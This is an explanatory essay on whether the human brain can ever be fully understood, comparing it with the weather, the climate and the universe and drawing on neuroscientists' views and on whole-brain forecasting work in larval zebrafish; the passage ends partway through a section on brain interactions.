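# Can the Brain Be Fully Understood? The Comparison with the Climate and the Universe, and What It Means for Forecasts of Machine Intelligence

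## What does the claim say, and what would count as understanding the brain?

The human brain consists of nerve cells, called neurons, and the cells that support them. It produces perception, movement, memory, language and thought. Neuroscience, the study of nervous systems, has sorted many of the brain's cells into types and worked out what many of its regions do, but it has no general account of how the parts together produce a mind. Some neuroscientists think it never will, while others expect an explanation in time. Scientists have compared the brain to the weather, a great city and the universe, where many things happen at once and affect one another. The disagreement also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, because people who think engineers must understand the brain before they can match it will see the brain's difficulty as a reason to expect a long wait.

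### From "very hard" to "never"

People who call the brain beyond understanding can mean different things. Many mean only that it is very hard to understand, and usually express this with a superlative. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, calls the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. In *Christof Koch on Free Will*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he said nearly the same of the mammalian cerebral cortex, the brain's outer sheet, which mice also have. The physicist Sean Carroll agrees on his Mindscape Podcast, and adds that he went into physics because brains were too complex for him.

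There is no agreed scale of complexity for ranking a brain above a rainforest, so it is hard to know what would refute the claim that the brain is the most complex object known. Even if the claim is true, the brain might still be understandable, so calling it incomprehensible takes a further argument. Scott Huettel of Duke University gave a short one in Live Science's *Greatest Mysteries*, presenting it as the standard answer in his field. He argued that complexity makes simple models of the brain impractical and accurate models impossible to comprehend.

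A stronger version of the claim puts the brain in the same class as the climate or the universe. David Poeppel, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University, once said in a talk in Congress that the two biggest problems in science he could think of were the structure of the universe and the structure and function of the human mind and brain. But he was ranking the problems by size and interest. He thinks the universe is remote and abstract, while the brain is complicated but close at hand. In *Elusive Cures* (2025), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust does compare the kinds of system involved. She expects the brain to prove "more like the weather than a domino chain", though easier to influence than the weather.

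The strongest version of the claim is that nobody will ever fully understand the brain. In 2020, Grigori Guitchounts, who was finishing a doctorate on rat brains, asked the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman for Nautilus whether a holistic understanding would ever come. Lichtman answered "No" and compared the brain to New York City. Anyone can look up data on the city, but so much happens there at once that no one can ever say they "get" it. Koch was more guarded, telling the Allen Institute in 2022 that people may grasp in principle how the brain works yet never fully understand it, because the details may exceed human capacity.

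Whether "never" is right depends heavily on what "fully" means. The strongest version of the claim denies that we can reach complete understanding, which would explain everything the brain does at every level. Working understanding is an explanation good enough to predict, repair or build for a stated purpose. Many of the scientists who say "never" rule out complete understanding but still expect a great deal of working understanding, and these views are consistent.

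### Neurons, synapses and glia

A neuron passes signals to other cells. At a synapse, the junction where two neurons meet, molecules called neurotransmitters cross a narrow gap from one neuron to the other's dendrites, the branching arms that take in signals. Some neurotransmitters make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. If the first effect outweighs the second, a sharp pulse of electricity runs down the neuron's axon, a long fibre, to its terminals, where it triggers the release of neurotransmitter onto the next cells.

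Nearly everything else varies. According to Quanta Magazine, some neurons pass electrical current directly instead of using a chemical. Some carry information by whether they fire, others by how fast they fire. Neuromodulators, a group of molecules that act more slowly and spread more widely, change the behaviour of whole networks over seconds to minutes. Stephen Smith, also of the Allen Institute, counts hundreds of such diffusing molecules, each with its own receptors, and thinks researchers missed many of them because synapses are much easier to see under a microscope.

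The best-known number about the brain is 86 billion neurons. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which found a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the population average is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 billion, or about 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and got a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals meet only at about 73 billion. Goriely considers age, sex, brain weight and laboratory error as explanations, finds none of them established, and concludes that nobody knows the number.

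Glia are the main non-neuronal cells in the brain. For half a century neuroscientists believed that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, reviewed 150 years of counts and put the number of glia below 100 billion, with less than one per neuron. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports 84 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia, and places only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons in the cerebral cortex. The ratio of glia to neurons varies by region. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports one and a half glia per neuron in a patch of human temporal cortex.

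Synapse counts are even rougher. Quanta Magazine gives 100 trillion connections and the Allen Institute nearly a quadrillion, almost ten times as many. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives 150 trillion, based on an average of about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron. Dividing the total by that average gives about 21 billion neurons, roughly the number in the cortex, so the 150 trillion probably leaves out the synapses of the other four-fifths of the brain's neurons.

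The brain is a complex system because its neurons differ from one another and what each does depends on what thousands of others are doing. Rust, in The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, explains that a complex system's behaviour is hard to predict from its parts alone because it depends on how they interact. Individual neurons are also complex. An artificial neural network, a program built from layers of very simplified neurons, needs five to eight layers to reach the complexity of a single biological neuron. Size alone does not make the brain hard to understand. Goriely estimates that a person has around 25 trillion red blood cells, nearly three hundred times the number of neurons, but red cells are so alike that a doctor can learn most of what matters from their concentration.

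A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Guitchounts reports that a connectome of one mouse brain would take up two exabytes, or two billion gigabytes. Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for decades. They are still studying how those connections produce the worm's behaviour, so they arguably don't fully understand the worm even with a complete diagram.

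### Marr's three questions

The vision scientist David Marr proposed that an account of any information-processing system should answer three questions, now usually called levels of analysis: what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure.

A maggot neuron that responds when the body stretches illustrates the difference. The historian of science Matthew Cobb writes in Quanta Magazine that it has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and that it fires faster the further the body stretches. The problem it solves is how to register the amount of stretch. The procedure is to encode that amount as a firing rate. The physical parts are the cell and its 330 connections. An engineer could produce the same code with a strain gauge and a pulse generator, so different parts can carry out the same procedure. Someone who had a perfect map of the 330 connections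 but didn't know that maggots crawl might take a long time to work out what the cell was for.

Ehud Ahissar of the Weizmann Institute objects to this scheme in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025). He argues that Marr's school treats brains as machines for solving known tasks, but nobody gave brains a task, and they evolved by continuously managing to survive. The objection matters little for the maggot's neuron, because "registering stretch" fairly describes what the cell contributes to survival. It matters more for complex mental activity such as daydreaming. Nobody has stated as precisely what problem a daydream solves, and a researcher who insists on finding one may invent it.

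### Five things people mean by "understand"

Marr's questions concern what an explanation should contain, but neuroscientists also disagree about what someone who had it should be able to do. Cashin-Garbutt (2022), in *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, collected nine answers for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. Those answers and the ones the Centre gathered in 2025 contain at least five separate tests: predicting, controlling, explaining the mechanism, describing compactly and building. The maggot's neuron shows how a person might pass one test and fail another.

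Arjun Bharioke, who works on neural circuits in Basel, would accept prediction as the test of understanding. He would like to be able to look at a group of neurons, with their connections and activity, guess what a given neuron will do next, and then check. He says the field doesn't yet have even general rules for making such guesses. Some predictions would be easy to make for the maggot. A student could record the neuron's firing rate at ten different amounts of stretch, draw a curve through the points, and use it to predict the rate at an eleventh. The student would predict well without knowing why the curve has that shape.

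Michele Basso, a neuroscientist at UCLA, judges understanding by control, meaning the ability to take a broken thing apart and get it working again. Ben Hayden of the University of Minnesota would count the problem as partly solved if an intervention reduced the burden of addiction, depression or anxiety by 2% for 10% of the population, and he would not much care whether anyone understood the brain. An experimenter who used an electrode to make the maggot's neuron fire would have this kind of control, perhaps without knowing that the firing rate represents stretch. Prediction is also possible without control. For example, forecasters can predict a hurricane's path but cannot change it.

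Others think neither is enough without the mechanism. Anne Churchland, also at UCLA, says that to understand decision-making she would need to know which parts of the brain take part, how and when they communicate, what computations they perform and how they perform them. Sarah Ruediger, at the University of California, San Francisco, says researchers can record from many cells and disturb them at will, but have no good formal description of the computation that would explain why a given disturbance changes behaviour as it does. Knowing a mechanism does not guarantee prediction, either. A physiologist might know every step by which stretch sets off a pulse in the maggot's cell and still misjudge its firing in a crawling animal, because the cell's other inputs also affect it.

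Zahid Padamsey, of the University of Edinburgh, adds that understanding the brain means using as few parameters as possible to predict how it will react. A supercomputer that simulated every atom of a brain would predict correctly, he says, but "we wouldn't understand anything", because the model would be as unwieldy as the brain. He wants the brain to be compressible, meaning that an accurate description of it takes far fewer terms than a list of all its parts and states. For example, "more stretch, faster firing" compresses the maggot's neuron into four words, but it omits where the neuron's 200 outputs go.

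This test is hard to reconcile with the idea of complete understanding, because a description is made compact by leaving things out. Guitchounts recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers, never satisfied, finally draw a map as large as the empire. Unless the brain can be compressed without losing any detail, no account of it can be both complete and graspable, and we would learn little about neuroscience from its failure to produce one.

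The last test of understanding is building a machine that does what the brain does. Joe Paton, of the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown in Lisbon, calls this the litmus test. He adds that the machine need not copy the brain exactly if it reproduces a large share of behaviour without much of the biological detail. Ahissar likes the test because trying to build from a theory that cannot work reveals that it is wrong. Bharioke is unconvinced, since a person could make a replica without being able to reason about what it will do. The strain gauge and pulse generator also count against Paton's test, because they reproduce what the maggot's neuron does even though their builder may know nothing about maggots.

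It also matters who has to do the understanding. Koch suggests that people may come to rely on computer models that give correct answers about the brain "without us knowing why". Such a model would pass Bharioke's test of prediction but fail Padamsey's. Saskia de Vries, a colleague of Koch's, distinguishes what one brain can grasp from what many brains can grasp together, and believes in the collective ability. Engineers already rely on collective understanding, since no single person knows every part of an airliner. Lichtman's example of New York is a harder case, because the city has many experts on its sewers, rents and politics but nobody who would claim to understand the whole.

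### From "never" to "eventually"

In August 2025 the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre published twelve invited answers to the question of whether anyone will ever truly understand the brain, grouped under headings from "Never" to "Eventually!". One of the twelve contributors, Emily Murphy, is a professor of law. The nine people in the 2022 collection had all given seminars at the Centre. Because of how the contributors were chosen, neither collection can show how neuroscientists in general would answer.

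The answers differ less than their headings suggest. Seven of the twelve answers explicitly rule out complete understanding, and those seven appear under all five headings. One is Ahissar's, which the Centre placed under "Eventually!". He describes science as a loop between theory and experiment that gets closer to full understanding without ever reaching it. He expects practical understanding, enough to build robots or to help people with impaired speech or perception, to grow gradually. Megha Sehgal, of the University of California, Los Angeles, says only "not in my lifetime", reasoning that researchers barely understand how a single neuron computes.

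Some of the reasons behind "never" are weaker than others. Martin Munz, in Basel, thinks complete understanding is unattainable because people can always ask more detailed questions. Churchland had made a similar point in 2022, saying that once someone finds which areas take part in a decision, the next question is how the animal learned to decide. This is true of every science. A geologist could spend a lifetime asking questions about one pebble. If endless questions make complete understanding impossible, then a pebble can't be completely understood either, and comparing the brain with the universe adds nothing to the argument.

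Botond Roska, also in Basel, and Pieter Goltstein, in Munich, give a more substantive reason. Roska says that even if researchers learned what every circuit does at the resolution of single cells, they would still have to study each cell's genes and proteins, and the interactions across all those scales. Goltstein adds that the brain gets no simpler at smaller scales, since a single cell is itself enormously complex. But liver cells are also full of genes and proteins, so the argument needs the further premise that small-scale detail affects what the brain as a whole does. Goltstein leaves that open, saying that researchers would have to learn how the levels interact, "if they all do so", and where the most important parts lie.

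Mark Walton, of Oxford, instead doubts that a neuroscientific account of how a great novel comes about would ever be useful. He points out that people have studied the humanities for far longer than neuroscience without coming close to understanding human culture. His doubt is about whether brain science is the right level of description, so it would remain even if the brain were fully mapped.

Peter Dayan, of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, separates the two standards most clearly. He puts the chance of a complete understanding, with nothing underspecified, at "essentially zero", and notes that even particle physicists, whose model is extraordinarily predictive, have not claimed one. He would accept a description coarse enough to use and accurate enough for most of the questions he wants to ask, one that gives good enough predictions or helps design therapies that mostly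 work. A scientist with other questions might find the same description inadequate, so for Dayan understanding is always relative to a purpose. He hopes for this kind of understanding in psychiatry in the medium term, and expects most such progress to come without detailed knowledge of the molecules at a particular synapse. Because he all but rules out complete understanding but is fairly hopeful about working understanding, quoting only half of his answer could make him seem to support either side.

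Dileep George, whom the Centre lists as affiliated with DeepMind and Vicarious AI, is the only contributor who defines success without adding that it is out of reach. Researchers would have to build systems with the generalization, flexibility, data-efficiency and common sense of humans, and in 2025 he judged AI systems far from that. They would also have to map such a system in detail onto the neurobiology of the brain, down to the microcircuits of the cortex, thalamus and hippocampus, so that they could run neurobiology experiments virtually. The mapping requirement addresses the strain-gauge objection, because a machine that merely matched human performance would fail the test. George still asks for less than complete understanding, since he does not require every gene and protein. He gives no date, and the obstacles he names are partly social. Someone has to assemble a team with the right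 perspective and keep it on the problem for long enough, while existing AI technology offers quicker rewards to the same people, George included.

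## How does the brain compare with the climate and the universe?

The brain, the climate and the universe are hard to understand for different reasons, though people who group them together usually mean that all three are too complicated to explain completely. Meteorologists know the laws that govern moving air but cannot forecast whether it will rain on a given day two months from now. Cosmologists can summarise much of what they see in the large-scale universe with six numbers, but they do not know what most of the universe consists of. Neuroscientists have no such equations or short summary for the whole brain, but they can experiment on brains, whereas cosmologists cannot experiment on galaxies. The table below treats weather and climate separately because scientists can project the climate, the average of the weather over decades, much further ahead than the weather.

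| | Weather | Climate | Universe at large scales | Brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do scientists know the governing laws? | Yes, those of fluids and heat | Yes, but models approximate clouds | Partly; dark matter and dark energy remain unexplained | For molecules and much of the single cell, but not for whole circuits |
| Can they measure its state? | Well, with gaps | Well for recent decades | Positions of millions of galaxies | Most neurons in a larval fish, about once a second; a tiny fraction in mammals |
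| Can they experiment? | A little, without a second storm for comparison | Only in simulations | Only in simulations | Yes, widely in animals and within limits in people |
| Is it compressible? | Not much, for a particular day | Yes, for averages | Yes, for statistics | Unknown |
| Can they predict it? | For days | Averages, for given emissions | Statistics, but not individual galaxies | Weakly, for seconds, in a larval fish |
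| Can they control it? | Hardly at all | Indirectly, through emissions | No | Partly, with drugs and stimulation |

### Chaos and the weather

The weather is hard to forecast because it is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow until prediction fails. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in a very simple model of air that is warm below and cool above. The model has three quantities that change over time:

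dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the speed at which the air turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking air, and z is how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. The other three symbols are fixed numbers, which Lorenz set to σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, where ρ represents how strongly the air is heated. With those values the air turns one way for a while and then the other, in a pattern that never repeats. Two runs that start almost identically stay close at first, then drift apart until they are no more alike than any two runs of the model. The equations contain no randomness, so anyone who knew the starting values exactly could in principle calculate the whole future.

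Nobody knows the starting values perfectly, and better measurement helps less than one might expect. Suppose that errors double every two days, that today's temperature measurements are off by 1°C, and that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches 8°C. The error reaches 8°C after three doublings, so the forecast lasts 6 days. With instruments a thousand times more accurate, the starting error would be 0.001°C and would take about thirteen doublings to reach 8°C, so the forecast would last about 26 days. The improvement adds about ten doublings, whatever the doubling time, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

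Even this may be too generous, because the real atmosphere has no single doubling time. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in continent-sized weather systems, and they spread to the larger features. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added one day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, the total gain could never exceed two days. Lorenz raised the possibility of such a limit in 1969.

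This difficulty has little to do with not knowing the laws, and the brain might share it. But the brain's unpredictability today is poor evidence that it is chaotic. Neuroscientists lack both the equations and most of the measurements, and either gap can make a forecast fail even in a system that isn't chaotic.

### Why the climate is easier to project than the weather

Chaos limits forecasts of particular days but has much less effect on averages. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on 3 July 2050, but July will predictably be warmer than January. Similarly, climate scientists can project long-run averages because these depend heavily on how much energy the Earth absorbs and how much it radiates into space.

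Climate scientists use a standard measure called equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. That doubling alone would warm the planet by about 1°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity*. Feedbacks add to this. For example, a warmer world has less ice and snow to reflect sunlight, so it warms further. If each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree, the initial 1°C grows to 1/(1 − f) degrees. An f of 0.6 gives 2.5°C and an f of 0.75 gives 4°C, so a modest uncertainty about feedbacks becomes a large uncertainty about warming.

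In 1979 the Charney Report, from the US National Academy of Sciences, put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the estimate hardly changed for about four decades. Clouds were a large part of the problem, because they can both warm and cool the planet and their net effect is hard to model. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the 1979 range, and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

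The Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small* reported in 2020 that the models developed for the IPCC's assessment had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider spread than the Charney Report's. The IPCC reached its narrower range by combining several lines of evidence, not because the models agreed with one another. An earlier assessment that the Met Office describes had allowed up to an 18% chance of a value above 4.5°C.

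Climate science therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about the brain. The small-scale detail of clouds affects the whole climate, and Roska and Goltstein's argument from the complexity of single cells needs something similar to be true of the brain. Forty years of work on one number also shows how slow progress on such detail can be. On the other hand, climate scientists did narrow the range for that number, and long before that they made useful projections without being able to follow every cloud. Neurologists can have a similar working understanding of the brain when they estimate how much a drug will reduce the number of seizures in a group of patients, even if they can't say when anyone's next seizure will come.

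### Six numbers for the universe

The universe is vastly larger than the brain, but cosmologists can describe its large-scale features more briefly than anyone can describe a brain. Their standard model, called ΛCDM, fits much of the large-scale data with six numbers. One possible set is the amount of ordinary matter, the amount of dark matter, the rate of expansion, how uneven the early universe was, how that unevenness varied with scale, and how much of the oldest light was later scattered by gas. Cosmologists can use these numbers to calculate how strongly galaxies should cluster at different distances. They can't calculate where any particular galaxy should be, because the model describes the universe only statistically.

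The nature of the model's main ingredients, dark matter and dark energy, is also unknown. Dark matter has gravity but gives off no light, and dark energy is the name for whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. Different methods of measuring the expansion rate also give conflicting results. *Dynamical Dark Energy and the Unresolved Hubble Tension* (2025) still treats this problem, called the Hubble tension, as open.

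Recent data have added to doubts about the model. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) uses 5,000 robotically positioned optical fibres to measure the distances to galaxies and to quasars, the bright centres of some distant galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler to see how much the universe had expanded at different times. DESI's second data set covers more than 14 million objects and gives that distance to within 0.65% for light that set out over ten billion years ago.

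Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, used these data to test cosmological models. Combined with other observations, the data fitted somewhat better if dark energy changes over time than if it is constant, but not by enough to meet physicists' usual standard for a discovery. Cosmologists are still checking this result. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) uses a different kind of evidence, which is how the gravity of matter in front of distant galaxies slightly distorts their images.

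If dark energy does change, the usual way to describe the change adds two numbers to the model, for a total of eight. Even a serious revision would leave the universe highly compressible in this statistical sense. Cosmologists have a compact description of the universe but can't explain some of its ingredients. Neuroscientists know a good deal about what the brain is made of, but they have no compact description of it. Since each field has much of what the other lacks, comparing them can't show that an explanation of the brain is out of reach.

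### Does the brain look like the cosmic web?

Some people take the comparison more literally. Galaxies gather in clusters and long filaments with nearly empty space between them, and maps of this "cosmic web" look like microscope pictures of brain tissue. Vazza and Feletti (2020), an astrophysicist and a neurosurgeon, tried to measure the resemblance in *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web*. They took thin slices of human cerebral cortex and cerebellum, which surgeons had removed to reach tumours, stained the filaments inside the neurons, and compared the images with twelve slices of a simulated universe.

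Their first measure was the power spectrum, which shows how much of the unevenness in an image comes from structures of each size. At low magnification the two sets of images were not very similar. At the highest magnification they used, the spectra of the brain slices and the cosmic slices agreed closely over a range of sizes. Clouds, tree branches and turbulent water gave different spectra, so the method doesn't simply find a match everywhere. But the spectra have no common scale. Vazza and Feletti decided which length in the brain should correspond to which length in the universe after a preliminary comparison of the curves, and this made a good match easier to find. The gap they had to bridge was enormous, more than 27 orders of magnitude according to Technology Networks' *What Do the Universe and Human Brain Have in Common?*

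Two different images can also have the same power spectrum. Randomly shifting each ripple of light and dark in a photograph of a face, without changing the ripple's strength, produces an image that looks like noise but has the same spectrum. Vazza and Feletti acknowledge this weakness, so they added a second set of measures. They treated bright spots in each image as the nodes of a network, linked any two that were close enough together, and calculated how many links the nodes had and how often a node's neighbours were linked to each other.

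Vazza and Feletti say they based these links on proximity instead of true wiring so that they could treat both systems alike, and they call their choice of linking distance arbitrary. The links are not the brain's real connections, since two neurons can touch without sharing a synapse and an axon can join cells several millimetres apart. In the University of Bologna's *Does the human brain resemble the Universe?*, Feletti suggested that connectivity in the two networks probably evolves by similar physical principles. The measurements support this only weakly, because different processes can produce similar patterns.

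*AI-Assisted Geometric Analysis of Cultured Neuronal Networks* (2025) repeated the comparison using neurons grown in a dish and again found similar figures. The clustering coefficient, which is higher when a node's neighbours are also linked to each other, was about 0.4 to 0.6 in both networks. The paper acknowledges that the underlying physics differ. *Exploring Connections Between Cosmos & Mind Through Six Interactive Art Installations* (2020) points out that the cosmic web, unlike the brain, carries no messages because the distances are too great, and that its filaments have no definite edges, whereas a membrane encloses every neuron.

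Even a perfect statistical match would not make the two systems equally hard to understand. The cosmic images in Vazza and Feletti's study came from a simulation that started with a nearly smooth universe and applied known physics until a realistic web formed. Nobody can simulate the cortex this way and get circuits that work like a person's. Explaining the brain would also require finding out what its signals mean, and a filament of galaxies has no such meaning to work out.

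### Is the brain as uncontrollable as a hurricane?

Rust's comparison in her essay for The Transmitter is more useful because it concerns control. She asks whether doctors can hope to steer the brain out of seizures, depression and psychosis if these are like hurricanes. Her worry comes from the history of meteorology. In the mid-1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the inventor Vladimir Zworykin asked the US government to fund computers that would first predict the weather and then control it. Forecasting succeeded, but efforts to control the weather mostly failed.

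In 1947 an American team called Project Cirrus dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The hurricane turned by 130 degrees and hit Georgia. With no untouched hurricane for comparison, the team couldn't tell whether the dry ice had caused the turn, but either way they had not controlled it. Project Stormfury took up the idea in 1962 and continued for decades without success. Rust thinks chaos is why nobody can yet move a hurricane predictably.

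Whether the brain is chaotic is less clear. Rust discusses the critical brain hypothesis, which holds that the brain keeps itself at the boundary between order and disorder. Suppose that each neuron that fires sets off m others on average, so that the boundary is at m = 1. If m is below 1, one spike leads to 1/(1 − m) spikes in total, the same formula as for climate feedbacks. That makes 2 spikes when m is 0.5 and 100 when m is 0.99. Above 1, activity can grow until something stops it, as in a seizure. Signals die out quickly in a network with m far below 1, but when m is close to 1 they can travel a long way without activating every neuron. Artificial networks with feedback connections tend to work best near this boundary.

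Some evidence suggests that real brains operate in a critical state. In cell cultures, researchers have seen bursts of firing whose sizes follow a power law, with many small bursts and a few very large ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Rust counts this as support for the hypothesis but calls the evidence far from definitive. Power laws can also arise in systems that are not critical. The ideal experiment would be to reset a brain to almost the same starting state and watch its activity unfold again, but this is impossible.

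Rust put her question to 14 experts in complex systems. Several answered that a brain differs from a storm because it regulates itself. One compared this to how the body keeps its temperature steady, and argued that a treatment that repaired a faulty regulating mechanism could leave the rest to that mechanism. Another studies the nerve cells that control a crustacean's stomach, which keep working through temperature swings of more than 20°C. Seizures are also consistent with self-regulation, because they usually stop by themselves within minutes.

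This is a good reason to doubt that doctors need to control every neuron, but regulation can also make treatment harder. The expert who hoped to repair faulty mechanisms warned that one molecule may belong to several mechanisms, so fixing one mechanism could break another. A brain that has adapted to a disease may also respond to treatment differently from a healthy one. Another respondent doubted that the tools to control a network of neurons exist. A physicist can act on all the atoms of a magnet with one magnetic field, but changing a network's activity in a chosen way would require exciting some neurons and inhibiting others in a complicated pattern.

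Others thought that even a chaotic brain might be controllable. Kanaka Rajan, who has written theories of the brain as a chaotic system, says that when an animal attends to what it senses, its circuits can turn down the chaos they generate, and that recordings from several brain areas have confirmed this. Another expert pointed out that in Lorenz's equations, nudging x, y or z gives little control over the distant future, but changing the fixed numbers can remove the chaos altogether. If ρ falls from 28 to 10, for example, the air settles into a steady circulation, with z equal to 9 and x and y both about 4.9 or both about −4.9. The expert suspects that many neuromodulators work this way, changing how activity flows through a circuit without setting the activity itself.

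Doctors already use stimulation to reduce tremor, seizures and depression in some patients, so the brain is more controllable than a hurricane in at least some respects. But one respondent thinks that forecasting specific brain states far in advance is fundamentally impossible, and the argument from self-regulation doesn't contradict this. A thermostat, for example, makes a room's temperature predictable without making it any easier to predict the path of a speck of dust in the air.

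### Forecasting the brain of a fish

Researchers have begun to test how far ahead they can predict a brain's activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) set up a public forecasting contest for the brain of a larval zebrafish, modelled partly on a similar contest for weather forecasts. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, and they are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record activity throughout the brain at the level of single cells. By contrast, a well-known competition that used mouse data covered less than 0.1% of the animal's neurons.

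The team used a six-day-old fish whose neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, a sign that the neuron has been firing. They held its head still and showed it moving stripes, flashes and other patterns in eight conditions, followed by darkness in a ninth. A microscope scanned nearly the whole brain every 0.914 seconds for about two hours, and software picked out 71,721 cells that appeared to be neurons. The resulting table lists the brightness of each cell at 7,879 time steps.

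A forecasting model receives either the last 4 steps of activity (less than four seconds) or the last 256 (nearly four minutes) and predicts the next 32 steps (about half a minute) for every neuron. The score is the average size of the error, measured as a fraction of each cell's baseline brightness. Because a model can score well by predicting little change in quiet cells, the team compared the models with two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response to whatever pattern the fish is seeing.

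Most models beat these simple methods overall, but not in every test. When models were given only the last few seconds of activity and had to predict the final step of the half-minute, just 53 of 120 runs did better than the average response to the pattern. Many models also improved little when given the activity of other neurons. This is surprising in a system whose parts interact so much, though it may reflect the limits of the models more than how the fish's brain works.

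Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, did better by giving a neural network the three-dimensional video of the brain instead of a separate record for each cell. They borrowed part of the network's design from weather forecasting. With the short context, its average error was about 0.027, or 2.7% of baseline brightness. Even so, the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded activity over the half-minute averaged only 0.15, where 1 means they rose and fell exactly together and 0 means no relation. With nearly four minutes of context, the correlation rose to 0.19.

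Immer and colleagues also tested whether the network used the relations between cells. When they randomly reassigned the recordings among the neurons, the error rose from 0.0267 to 0.0272. The increase was small but statistically clear, so the arrangement of the cells did carry useful information. Training the network first on recordings from eight other fish did not help, but adding about 14% more data from the same fish did. The network is a kind of digital twin, a model fitted to recordings from a particular brain to predict its responses, and what it learns may not carry over well to another fish.

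It is hard to know how much better anyone could do. Some of the brain's activity is random, because a synapse doesn't release neurotransmitter every time a signal reaches it, and some depends on smells and sounds that the team did not control. Even a perfect model would make some errors, and Lueckmann and colleagues don't know how many. The microscope also blurs its recordings. It takes about one reading a second, while zebrafish neurons can fire around a hundred times as fast. A correlation of 0.15 could reflect weak models, poor measurements or true unpredictability, and the contest results aren't yet enough to tell these apart.

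Automated systems have since worked on the same problem. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a language model to rewrite forecasting programs repeatedly, tracking which versions scored well, and report expert-level results on ZAPBench. *Aster* (2026) describes another such system, which equalled the best human-designed model at predicting a single step ahead from the short context. Both had an average error of 0.0182, lower than the 0.027 above because one step is easier to predict than 32. The human-designed model trained for 576 processor-hours (36 hours on 16 processors), and *Aster* reports needing 190 times less computing, or about three processor-hours.

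These systems make forecasting programs easier to find, but the programs don't necessarily explain the fish's brain. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from making a discovery, which requires reasoning about causes.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) offers a way to check whether a model has learned the true mechanism, using a simulated zebrafish whose workings the researchers already know. They can compare each simulated neuron's actual influence on the others with the influence the model has inferred. They also test the model on a kind of stimulus left out of its training, assuming that it should still predict well if it has learned the mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues had run a similar test on the real fish, keeping one condition out of training. On that condition, the video network beat its rivals at predicting the next step, but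 not at predicting further ahead.

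## Do the brain's interactions prevent an explanation in terms of its parts?

Many of the models in the zebrafish contest gained little from knowing what other neurons were doing. Yet a common reason for thinking that nobody will explain the brain is that its parts affect one another so much. The argument has three steps:

1. The brain's functions arise from interactions among its parts.
2. Researchers who study a part on its own lose its interactions with the others.
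3. Therefore, studying the parts cannot explain the whole.

Few neuroscientists would dispute the two premises. But "studying the parts" can mean studying each part by itself, or studying the parts together to find out how they affect one another. The premises show only that studying each part by itself is not enough. The conclusion also requires that nobody can work out how the parts are organised, or that the brain has properties that even its organisation wouldn't explain.

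Neuroscientists long studied the brain's parts in isolation, largely because they lacked the tools to do anything else. In CERN Courier's *Neuroscience explores our internal universe* (2008), Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research recalls that until about a decade earlier, most researchers who measured the brain's electrical signals recorded from one cell at a time. Singer points out in *The Brain, a Complex Self-organizing System* (2009) that researchers could not tell from such recordings which cells were working together.

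### The orchestra, with and without a conductor

Several scientists have compared the brain to an orchestra to make different points. In *The entangled brain*, an essay for Aeon, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa describes violins that join the woodwinds for one phrase and the cellos for the next. He thinks brain regions form and leave groups in the same way, and he argues against the idea that each region has its own function. Neuroscientists have never managed to list what every area does, he says, because research keeps finding more functions that each area takes part in. He would instead treat groups of neurons spread over many regions as the basic unit, which he acknowledges is still a minority view.

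Pessoa also compares the brain to a flock of starlings. Each bird follows simple rules for responding to its closest neighbours, and the flock can swerve away from a predator without any bird directing it.

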